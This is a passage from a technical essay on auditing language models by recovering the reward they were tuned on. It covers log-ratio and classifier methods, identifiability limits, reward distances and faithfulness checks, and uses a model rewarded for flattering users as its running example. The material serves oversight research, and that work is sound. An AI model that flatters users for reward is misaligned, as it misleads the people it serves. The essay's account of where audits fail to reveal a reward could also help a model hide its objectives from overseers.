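With $K = 1$, this loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\tau = 1$. Beigi and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show why it works. In the formula for the probability that a given candidate came from the tuned model, $Z(x)$ and the reference model's probabilities for the whole set appear in every term of the fraction, so they cancel. If a set contains one response of each kind from the example, the flattering one came from the tuned model with probability $2/(2+0.6+0.5)$, or about 65%, where each number is a response's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model.

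The method needs only samples from both models and relies on the same assumption about exponential rewards. The recovered score estimates $r/\beta$, not $r$, because Beigi and colleagues include $\beta$ in their formula for the tuned model but drop it when they solve for the reward. In their tests, the gains levelled off at about four reference responses per prompt and 50,000 pairs.

A classifier can also take one response at a time and estimate the probability $D$ that it came from the first of two sources. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) does this in a method called PARED and uses $\log D$ as the reward. The log-ratio, however, equals the log-odds, $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$. In the worked example, $D$ is 0.67 for the flattering answer and 0.375 for the plain one, so the gap in $\log D$ is 0.58, about half the true gap in log-ratios. Both measures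 rank responses the same way, but an auditor comparing the sizes of gaps should use the log-odds.

All classifiers of this kind pick up any difference between the two sets of texts, whether or not it is related to an objective. The sampling settings have to match, because if one model's responses were sampled at a higher temperature or with a lower length limit, the recovered reward will include that difference.

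Accuracy on held-out prompts also has to be compared with the highest accuracy possible. In the worked example, even a perfect reward would pick out the tuned model's response in only 74% of the pairs whose two responses differ, because the models often give the same kinds of answer. So a score of 74% could be the best possible, while a score of 95% with other models could mean only that they are easy to tell apart. An auditor with token probabilities can score the exact log-ratio on the same pairs and use its accuracy as the maximum.

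### The choice of reference model

A habit that both models share cancels out of the log-ratio, as with Mythos 5.1's remarks about graders. If the reference model in the example had the same probabilities as the tuned model, the recovered reward would be the same for every response, even though the tuned model flatters most users.

One remedy is to compare the tuned model with the pretrained model, before any training on example answers. This comparison covers everything the model learned after pretraining, but it also includes differences of little interest to an auditor, such as learning to answer a question instead of continuing it.

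A more radical remedy is to drop the reference model. Li and colleagues prove that when a model learns by predicting the next token, its logits (the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities) already solve a form of inverse reinforcement learning on the training text. The reward they recover for a whole response, which they call endogenous, is

$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

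where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a proof along the same lines. For responses padded to equal length, as Li and colleagues assume, this reward is equivalent to a log-ratio against a reference model that gives every token the same probability.

With $\alpha = 1$, the endogenous reward from the tuned model in the example is 0.69 higher for the flattering answer than for the plain one, and 1.10 higher for the plain answer than for the refusal. The second gap is now the larger one, although it was only 0.18 under the log-ratio, because most of it comes from habits the model had before tuning. An auditor could therefore use an endogenous reward to look for objectives that both models share, but they would be mixed with everything else that makes a text probable, including grammar and stock phrases.

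Li and colleagues tested whether this reward agrees with human judgements. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, the endogenous reward of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was correct 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward was correct 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. These results show that a model's probabilities often track what people prefer, which is what the researchers needed because they wanted to replace reward models, but they don't show that the reward describes what the model pursues. Li and colleagues also warn that a model trained on its own endogenous reward might amplify biases it picked up from its training text.

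### The choice of prompts

In the earlier example, the model's reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1.5 for agreeing with the user. When the user is right, an agreeing answer earns both amounts and beats a disagreeing one by 2.5. An auditor who samples only such prompts, however many, can estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight, because a reward of 2.5 for agreement and nothing for accuracy fits equally well. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns 1.5 and answering correctly earns 1, a difference of 0.5. With both kinds of prompt, the auditor has two equations for two unknowns and can recover both weights.

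The estimated reward depends on how common each kind of prompt is in the sample, as well as on which kinds are included. If the reward family is too simple to fit every prompt, the estimate will fit the common prompts better than the rare ones. An auditor who cares about users in distress has to include enough prompts from them, or fit a separate reward to those prompts.

The constant $Z(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the auditor can learn which response to a prompt the training favoured, but cannot compare rewards across prompts.

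### Learned and named features

A neural network that takes the whole response as input can pick up almost any difference between two models. Beigi and colleagues use one with about 98 million parameters. The auditor must then interpret this network before learning anything about the model being audited.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features avoids the need for a second network, but the features may be as hard to name as those Bou and colleagues use. Joselowitz and colleagues argue for a linear reward on the grounds that each feature is interpretable, yet their features are coordinates of the base model's internal representation of the text.

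PARED uses eight features chosen in advance: another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and length. A logistic classifier combines these features with their squares and pairwise products, for 44 terms in all. Wiliński and colleagues built PARED to align models. They compared demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 with responses from a model in training and rewarded the model for resembling the demonstrations. An auditor could use the same procedure but replace the demonstrations with the tuned model's responses, and the responses from the model in training with the reference model's.

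Because the features were named, it was easy to see that the reward favored longer responses. In an experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to imitate the demonstrations, the classifier gave length a positive weight, 2.57 for responses to adults and 3.75 for responses to children. When the researchers froze this reward and trained the model on it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. After training, the reward scored the model's responses above the demonstrations about 92% of the time, but a judge model preferred them to the original Qwen model's responses in 58% of decided comparisons, down from 79% before. When the researchers refitted the reward throughout training, length stayed near 648 tokens and the judge's preference rate rose to 86%. With a frozen reward that left out length, the rate was 84%.

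A reward that separates two sets of texts well can therefore still fail on texts outside both sets, as the frozen reward did once responses became long. It can also be poor at ranking a single model's responses. In another PARED experiment, a random demonstration scored higher than a random response from the open model GPT-OSS-20B in 83% of cases for adults and 91% for children. But when the researchers used the reward to choose the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred the chosen response to a random alternative in only 58% of decided comparisons. The researchers suspect that the 16 candidates were too alike. This result suggests that an audit should check whether the reward ranks the tuned model's own responses correctly, as well as whether it separates them from the reference model's.

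Named features also limit what an audit can find, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that PARED can't recover behaviour its features don't expose. None of its eight features measures agreement with the user, so a flattering model's reward might appear as a preference for length, or for whatever the scoring model scores as helpful. The readable weights are also easy to misinterpret, because length appears in nine of the 44 terms and its effect on the score depends on the values of the other features. A reasonable compromise is to fit one model using features named in the developer's specification, fit a flexible network to the same data, and treat any gap in their held-out accuracy as a sign that a feature is missing.

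### Whether implicit rewards generalise

An auditor with token probabilities can skip the fitting and compute log-ratios for test responses they write themselves, but the resulting scores can be misleading. Implicit reward models score responses by this same log-ratio, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) was among the papers reporting that they generalise worse than explicit ones, which put a linear layer on top of the model's hidden representation of the response. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause by training both kinds from the same language models on the same preference data.

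In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses and four disagreeing ones and trained the models to favour agreement. Both explicit and implicit rewards were always right on the original wording. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit rewards remained so, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An auditor who used the implicit reward to test one of these models on paraphrased responses would have concluded that it had learned to disagree.

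When a language model learns from a response, making that wording more likely takes probability away from other tokens that could appear in the same places, including the tokens of a paraphrase. An explicit reward carries over to new wording more easily because it is computed from hidden representations, which mostly reflect meaning.

Implicit rewards are sometimes more accurate than explicit rewards. After training on general chat data, they ranked 72% of pairs correctly on mathematics and code, which differ from chat in content as well as wording, compared with 62% for explicit rewards. But they did worse when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, at 60% compared with 67%. After training on mathematics, this gap was much larger, 52% compared with 99%, and both kinds were close to chance on unrelated subjects.

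Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do badly because the model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99% of test pairs but never produced a valid route. A response can therefore have a high log-ratio even if the model almost never gives it. If training raises a response's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million, its log-ratio is 4.6, far above the 0.69 for the flattering answer in the worked example. An auditor should report each response's probability under the tuned model alongside its log-ratio.

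In these experiments, Razin and colleagues trained models on fixed pairs of responses. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own samples tries many wordings of the same idea, so its log-ratios may depend less on exact phrasing, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it is safer to score responses that the models produced and to group them by meaning before comparing the two models. Otherwise, a conclusion about flattery could rest on the probability of one flattering sentence.

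## Which rewards behaviour cannot tell apart

Different rewards can lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an auditor could collect unlimited samples from both models, fit them perfectly and still not know the reward. A reward is identifiable if every other reward compatible with the behaviour differs from it only in ways that don't matter for what the auditor wants to do with it.

### Constant rewards and scale

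A reward that gives every response the same score makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any model perfectly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell called such degeneracy a key issue and suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

More data on an agent's behaviour can't rule out the possibility that it scores everything equally. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with a real goal. They therefore require a method to recover only rewards that aren't constant.

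When a language model is trained with a KL penalty, a constant reward cannot explain a tuned model that differs from the reference model. If the reward were constant, only the penalty would matter, and the best tuned model would be an exact copy of the reference model. This argument assumes that the tuned model is the optimum of the penalised objective.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best response unchanged. A language model's probabilities depend on $r/\beta$, so an auditor needs each model's $\beta$ to tell which of two models has the larger bonus for flattery.

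An agent that always takes its best option reveals even less. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A is unavailable it goes to C, the user's last choice. A language model usually gives some probability to all three, so an auditor who can read those probabilities could spot the problem while A is still available.

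### A constant for each prompt

Adding a number that depends only on the prompt gives another reward with the same optimal model:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* defines two such rewards as equivalent and proves that they imply the same preferences between responses and the same optimal model. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that is exactly $\beta$ times a log-ratio.

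This result covers the simplest audit, in which the model gives a single response to each prompt. If the auditor knows $\beta$ and both models' probabilities, and the tuned model is optimal, the log-ratio determines the reward up to a constant per prompt. The auditor still doesn't know how the model behaves on kinds of prompt nobody has tried, how rewards compare across prompts, or whether the model is optimal.

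The unknown constants make average rewards by topic meaningless. If responses to medical questions have a lower average recovered reward than responses about cooking, the auditor can't conclude that the model does worse on medicine or favours cooking as a topic. The function $f$ could add ten points to the reward for every medical response without changing the model's output.

### Moving reward between steps

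A model working through a task takes many actions, and each one affects the situation, called the state, in which it takes the next. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with $\gamma = 1$ later rewards count in full.

With several steps, there is a further way to change the reward without changing behaviour. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, and potential shaping adds the change in that number to the reward for each step:

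$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole task, the added terms cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states. The agent can't change the first state, and the potential of the last is zero by convention, so shaping changes the total discounted reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping preserves the optimal policies, and that any other added reward can change the optimal policies in some environment. Developers use shaping to reward intermediate progress and speed up learning.

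Suppose a coding model can run the tests and then report the results, or quit at either point. Two rewards explain its behaviour equally well.

| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0 | 1 |
| Report the results | 1 | 0 |
| Quit before running the tests | 0 | 0 |
| Quit after running the tests | 0 | −1 |

Reward B is reward A plus shaping from a potential that is 1 in the state where the tests have run and 0 elsewhere. Under both rewards, finishing the task earns 1 in total and quitting earns 0. If the reference model takes each option half the time and $\beta = 1$, the tuned model runs the tests 65% of the time and, once it has run them, reports the results 73% of the time, whichever reward the developer used.

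Behaviour reveals only the totals, so an auditor who reads only the first two rows of A or B would draw the wrong conclusion. Those rows of B suggest that the model values running tests and doesn't care about reporting, while the same rows of A suggest the opposite. The −1 for quitting after the tests makes B equivalent to A.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy. They consider rewards that depend on the state and the action, and agents that choose actions with some randomness because their objective also rewards it. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward fits:

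$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s)$$

The constant $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The function $v$ is the agent's expected future score from each state, which its behaviour doesn't reveal. With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 400 numbers, but the policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves the 100 values of $v$ free. With a KL penalty, the log-ratio replaces $\log\pi$, and if $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to the log-ratio plus a constant per prompt.

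The same ambiguity affects audits that score individual tokens. A model writes by adding tokens to the text so far, so there is only one path to each text. With $\gamma = 1$, any way of dividing a response's total reward among its tokens therefore amounts to shaping.

Suppose that flattering answers to the business-plan question all begin with "Brilliant", that no other answers do, and that the two models continue identically after that word. The log-ratio of "Brilliant" is 0.69, and every later token's is 0. An auditor who highlights tokens with high log-ratios would highlight only "Brilliant", even if the training reward scored the complete response regardless of how it began. Token scores can show where the two models' probabilities differ without showing which words affected the reward.

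### Outcomes the model doesn't control

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identify another ambiguity, which arises when an action can have several outcomes. They call it $S'$-redistribution. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour if they have the same average over the outcomes of each action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

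When an action can have several outcomes, behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same average over those outcomes. This affects agents that deal with users or tools, but not single responses, because adding a token to a text has only one outcome. Suppose a customer-service model apologises, and half the users thank it while the other half complain. A reward of 1 for any reply has the same average as a reward of 2 for thanks and 0 for a complaint. If 90% of users thank the model after release, the first average stays at 1 but the second rises to 1.8, and the two rewards may predict different behaviour.

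Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result about such changes. If an action's outcome probabilities differ between the test and deployment environments, then for any average value one chooses, some reward fits the test behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in deployment. Without further assumptions, then, an audit with simulated users guarantees nothing about real users who react differently. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome in arbitrary ways. An auditor can rule out most of these by restricting the reward family to a few plausible features, but that restriction is an assumption that the data can't confirm.

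### Harmless for one use, harmful for another

Skalse and colleagues also give a general criterion. A source of data is sufficient for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same answer for that purpose. The table shows how this criterion applies to an audit.

| Difference between two rewards | Harmless for | Misleading for |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, when $\beta$ is unknown | Ranking responses to a prompt | Comparing the size of a bonus between models |
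| A constant per prompt | Predicting the response to a given prompt | Comparing rewards between prompts or topics |
| Potential shaping | Predicting behaviour; comparing complete responses to a prompt | Finding the step or token that earned the reward |
| Different rewards for random outcomes, with the same average | Predicting behaviour with the same users and tools | Predicting behaviour when users or tools react differently |
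| Different rewards on untested kinds of prompt | Predicting behaviour on the tested kinds | Predicting behaviour anywhere else |

How much of the reward an auditor can recover also depends on how the agent chooses actions. A perfectly optimal policy shows the auditor only which actions are best in each state, and many rewards make the same actions best. If the agent's choice probabilities rise exponentially with the value of each action, and the auditor knows how steeply, the auditor can recover the reward up to shaping and $S'$-redistribution. An auditor who has samples instead of the policy itself also learns nothing about situations the agent can't reach.

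Imperfect choices are therefore more informative than perfect ones. This also holds when a person compares two courses of action. If the person never errs, their answers show only which is better, but if they err more often when the two are close, their answers also show how far apart the two are. This advantage depends on having unlimited data and knowing the exact form of the errors, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour is unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

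### Prompts that cannot separate two objectives

Amin and Singh compare choosing a reward's scale to choosing between dollars and cents, and argue that an analyst can ignore the choice. Ambiguity from insufficient data can be more serious, because the rewards that fit the data may predict different behaviour in situations nobody has observed.

The model that gets 1 point for accuracy and 1.5 for agreeing with the user is an example. When the user is right, a response is accurate exactly when it agrees with the user, so from such prompts we can recover only the sum of the two weights, 2.5. The table shows four rewards with this sum, for $\beta = 1$ and a reference model equally likely to agree or disagree.

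| Weight on accuracy | Weight on agreement | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 92% | 8% |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 92% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 92% | 62% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 92% | 92% |

If the user is right in every audit prompt, the fitting method will still return a single pair of weights. Many methods penalise the squares of the weights to keep them from growing. Such a method will return 1.25 for each, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares among the pairs that fit equally well. Refitting on fresh samples would give nearly the same weights every time, and the auditor might mistake this stability for accuracy. But the stability comes from the penalty, and the prediction for users who are wrong is 50% when the true figure is 62%.

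A few prompts in which the user is mistaken would be enough to distinguish the first row from the last. Distinguishing 62% from 50% takes about 130 responses. The auditor also needs an independent way to know that the user is wrong, which is easy to find for arithmetic but hard for a business plan.

### Choosing new environments and prompts

Amin and Singh propose to remove this ambiguity by experiment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x, and the path goes through another square, y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or y is too, but less so. To find out, the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The agent then goes to y, so y must be rewarding, and the distances can be used to estimate roughly how much.

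An experimenter with complete control over the environment needs very few experiments to estimate an agent's reward. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in each experiment. The agent then chooses between staying in a given state and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. The experimenter infers how good the state is from the value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches. Each experiment can halve the uncertainty about every state at once, so estimating the rewards of a thousand states to within 1% of the reward's range would take roughly 27 experiments. Amin and Singh consider such control unrealistic.

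When only some environments are available, they choose the next one greedily, picking whichever would eliminate the most remaining rewards even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. They tried this on ten-by-ten mazes in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Without repeated experiments, even their best estimate from any one of 100 random mazes misjudged some square by more than 5.

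An auditor can apply the same idea to prompts:

1. Keep several different rewards that fit the data so far.
2. Calculate what each predicts for a pool of untested prompts.
3. Run the model on the prompts where the predictions differ most, and refit.

In the example above, this procedure would pick prompts with a mistaken user if the pool contained any. But it can't find a difference that none of the candidate rewards can express. If no candidate has a term for agreement, they may all make the same wrong prediction. Bayesian methods, which give each candidate a probability, and the stricter margins of Patel and colleagues still need new prompts, since neither adds observations.

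Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. But in a fixed environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity, so they too suggest collecting data in several environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new tasks.

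Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward can determine that reward up to a single constant for the whole function, provided their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this fails: the data can't rule out a function that can be reached by shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to agents that differ only in their discount factor.

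For the coding model, the auditor could change the environment so that the session ends as soon as the tests have run. Under reward A, running the tests is then worth no more than quitting, so the model should run them 50% of the time. If reward B gives its 1 point for running the tests, regardless of what follows, the model should run them 73% of the time. But if B gives the point only for reaching a state where a report is possible, the model can no longer earn it, and B also predicts 50%. In that form, B is a shaped version of A in every environment, so no experiment of this kind can distinguish them. This case falls outside the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which covers rewards that don't depend on the resulting state.

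When a language model gives a single response to each prompt, no second environment can remove the constant in the reward for each prompt. The theorem's condition fails when $\gamma = 0$, because the auditor could add the same function of the prompt to the reward in both environments. Comparing rewards across prompts requires a setting where the model's choices affect what it must respond to next, and where training took those effects into account.

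Cao and colleagues also warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward. Finally, the theorem assumes that each agent behaves optimally in its own environment. An auditor usually has one finished model and can only tell it in the prompt that the session will end after the tests. The model may still run the tests because it learned to in training, even if doing so is no longer optimal.

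### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Auditors often need to compare rewards, such as a recovered reward and the training reward, or two estimates. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because a reward and its double can be far apart although they favour the same behaviour, while a reward with tiny values is close to its own negative, which favours the opposite behaviour. A useful distance first removes the differences that don't affect which behaviour the rewards favour. The result is a pseudometric, which can be zero for two functions that aren't identical, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

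Gleave and colleagues introduced the first widely used distance of this kind, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over randomly drawn states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, provided the chosen transitions cover those the agent will meet.

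Because EPIC draws states independently, it also compares rewards on transitions that can't happen in the training environment. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since such transitions may become possible after deployment. But a learned reward can be badly wrong on transitions unlike its training data, and Wulfe and colleagues argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that this makes the comparison inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, accounts for the environment's transition probabilities.

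Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a deeper problem: EPIC can report a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, has the form

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The function $c$ removes both shaping and $S'$-redistribution, $n$ measures the size of what is left, so that dividing by it removes the scale, and $m$ is an ordinary distance. (If $c(R)$ is zero everywhere, there is no division.) One choice of $c$ uses the expected future reward $V^{\pi}$ of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

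$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

For single responses, this means subtracting the average reward for each prompt. In the business-plan example, the log-ratios of the plain answer, the flattering answer and the refusal are −0.51, 0.69 and −0.69. Multiplying them by 0.1 and adding 5 gives rewards at a STARC distance of 0 from the originals. Suppose the developer wanted rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for the three responses. With the usual Euclidean length and distance for $n$ and $m$, the distance between the recovered reward and the intended one is 1.33, on a scale from 0 to 2.

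A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, where regret is the true reward lost by choosing between policies according to the wrong reward. In a test with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two other distances, EPIC and DARD.

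Estimates of the distance between two rewards can be far too large when they are computed from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, though the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact negative. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but an auditor who saw only the 0.90 might have reported a serious mismatch. One safeguard is to also estimate the distance between two rewards known to be equivalent, and to treat that estimate as the zero point.

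An auditor can also miss a problem because the distance is small. Regret is measured relative to the full range of reward available, so a recovered reward that is wrong on one prompt in a thousand may be very close to the intended one overall. An auditor looking for rare behaviour should calculate distances separately for the kinds of prompt that matter most.

An auditor without the true reward can still measure distances between rewards recovered by different methods. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at it. That is reasonable if the methods use different data. But methods that all use prompts in which the user is right, and all penalise squared weights, would recover the same wrong weights, 1.25 for accuracy and 1.25 for agreement.

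## Checking whether the recovered reward is faithful

Because several methods can recover the same wrong weights, an auditor also has to test the recovered reward against the model. A faithful reward describes what drives the model, even on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Five checks help test for faithfulness, and each shows something different.

| Check | What a good result shows | How a wrong reward can still pass |
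|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | The reward can tell the tuned model's responses from the reference model's on this kind of prompt | It relies on a cue that happens to accompany the real one |
| Calibration | The probabilities it implies match the observed frequencies | It is vague: 50% for every pair, in random order, is perfectly calibrated |
| Distance from the training reward | The two rewards score the chosen texts in similar ways | The tuned model learned something other than the training reward |
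| Retraining a model on the reward | The reward is enough to produce the behaviour the auditor measures | Many other rewards would produce it too |
| Prediction on new kinds of prompt | The reward still applies when the situation changes in this way | It fails on a kind of prompt that nobody tried |

Most of these checks are easy to pass. In the earlier example where the user is right in every prompt, four different weightings of accuracy and agreement fitted the data equally well. Each identifies the tuned model's response in 92% of the pairs whose responses differ, the best possible score, and each implies a probability of 92%, so all four are perfectly calibrated. On these prompts, each is at distance 0 from the training reward. If the auditor retrains a model on any of them with the same prompts, the new model agrees with the user 92% of the time, as the original does. Only the last check,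 which uses prompts where the user is wrong, can distinguish the four.

Overlapping teams at Imperial College London have tried the other four checks on language models in three studies. In each study's main experiments, they trained models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the training reward so they could compare the recovered reward with a known one.

### Accuracy depends on the labels and the pairs

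An accuracy figure for a recovered reward means little unless the reader knows what counts as a correct answer. The correct answer could be the response the tuned model wrote, the one the training reward prefers, or the one people label as better. A recovered reward that agrees with human toxicity labels measures toxicity, but the tuned model's behavior could still have a different cause.

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, Joselowitz and colleagues used human labels. They began with a toy problem in which a 70-million-parameter model completed sentences such as "The teacher is" with an adjective. Before reinforcement learning, 151 of its 500 adjectives were on a list of toxic ones, and afterwards none were. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90 for non-toxic sentences, which implies about 80% accuracy on a balanced set. The true reward was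 little more than a list of words, so a full recovery would have scored 100%. One likely reason for the gap is that the tuned model used only 31 different non-toxic adjectives, so its output provided little evidence about the rest of the list.

The main experiment used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers fitted a linear reward to each and tested it on 500 comments, half of which people had labelled toxic. They report an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model's reward and 88.52% for the larger model's, but the results in the paper's appendix imply lower figures. In those results, the smaller model's reward correctly classifies 50% of the toxic test comments and 99.2% of the others, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's reward correctly classifies 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the others, or 84.6% overall.

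Much of this accuracy probably comes from how the researchers built their pairs. They sorted them by toxicity, which steers any fit towards a toxicity detector. Each pass of the fit drew 50 sentences of each kind from a pool of 1,500. The training split also contained exactly 1,500 labelled comments, so the pool may have been those comments rather than text the models wrote.

The toxicity of the models' own outputs supports this suspicion. On a standard set of provocative sentence openings, reinforcement learning reduced the larger model's rate of toxic text only from 23.65% to 22.16%. If we draw one response from each version and exactly one is toxic, it comes from the untuned version just 52% of the time, so even a perfect toxicity detector could barely distinguish the two versions. For the smaller model, whose rate fell from 12.38% to 6.71%, the figure is 66%. Yet the larger model, which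 changed less, yielded the more accurate reward. Sorted pairs and a better internal representation of text would explain this, but a stronger signal in the tuned model's behaviour would not.

As a control, the researchers could sort the untuned model's outputs by toxicity, fit the same kind of reward to them, and compare its accuracy with that of the original reward. If the accuracy were the same, the result would not depend on the tuned model.

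Agreement with the training reward was also lower than the headline accuracy suggests. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the training reward on 72.0% of the test comments, while a reward that classified every comment as harmless would have agreed on about 64%. On 14.6% of the comments, the recovered reward was right and the training reward was wrong. This is a warning sign in an audit, because a recovered reward that corrects the training reward's mistakes will hide them from the auditor. Joselowitz and colleagues present it as a strength, which it would be in a toxicity filter. The tuned model might itself have avoided the training reward's mistakes, but the study did not test that.

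The researchers also recovered rewards from training runs that had hardly changed the toxicity of the text. The reward from one such run of the 70M model classed every test comment as harmless, which gave an accuracy of 50%. The 410M reward correctly classed 18.4% of the toxic comments and 97.6% of the others, an accuracy of 58%. Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that the method can detect bad training. But if training barely changed a model, a faithful reward should give all comments nearly the same score, so an accuracy near 50% may mean that the recovery worked.

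The 50% also depends on where the researchers drew the line between harmless and toxic. The smaller model's reward gave one group of comments an average score of 406.15 and the other 407.34, with standard deviations of about 1. If the scores are roughly normal, the same group would score higher in about 80% of random pairs with one comment from each group. But every score was far above the apparent cut-off of 0, so all the comments would get the same label. It is unclear which group scored higher, because the paper seems to swap the two labels elsewhere in the same passage. The AUC is a better measure because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

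A single run of 60 passes produced 60 reward models, eight of which classified text about equally well (F1 above 0.80, where F1 combines precision and recall) but assigned different scores. Some gave toxic text large negative scores, while others gave harmless text large positive ones. Adding a constant to the reward would explain this difference, because it turns a penalty for toxicity into a bonus for its absence without affecting behaviour. This explanation is simpler than that of Joselowitz and colleagues, who interpret the models as different human preferences from which a developer can choose. Snapshots from one run are also a poor sample of the rewards that fit the data, since each starts from the last. Different starting points, or rewards that deliberately use different features, would cover more of the range.

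Their robustness test has a similar weakness. They added random noise and found that the larger model's reward stayed accurate. But the rewards from the badly trained runs were just as robust, because their scores were so large that the noise made no difference.

### Confidence within a family of rewards

A single recovered reward doesn't show how many others fit the data. Bou and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) use a Bayesian method to recover a probability distribution over rewards instead. Their audit has three stages.

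1. Begin with a prior in which every weight is probably close to zero, and update it on pairs of responses using the Bradley-Terry model. The result is the posterior, which gives the plausibility of each set of weights in the light of the data.
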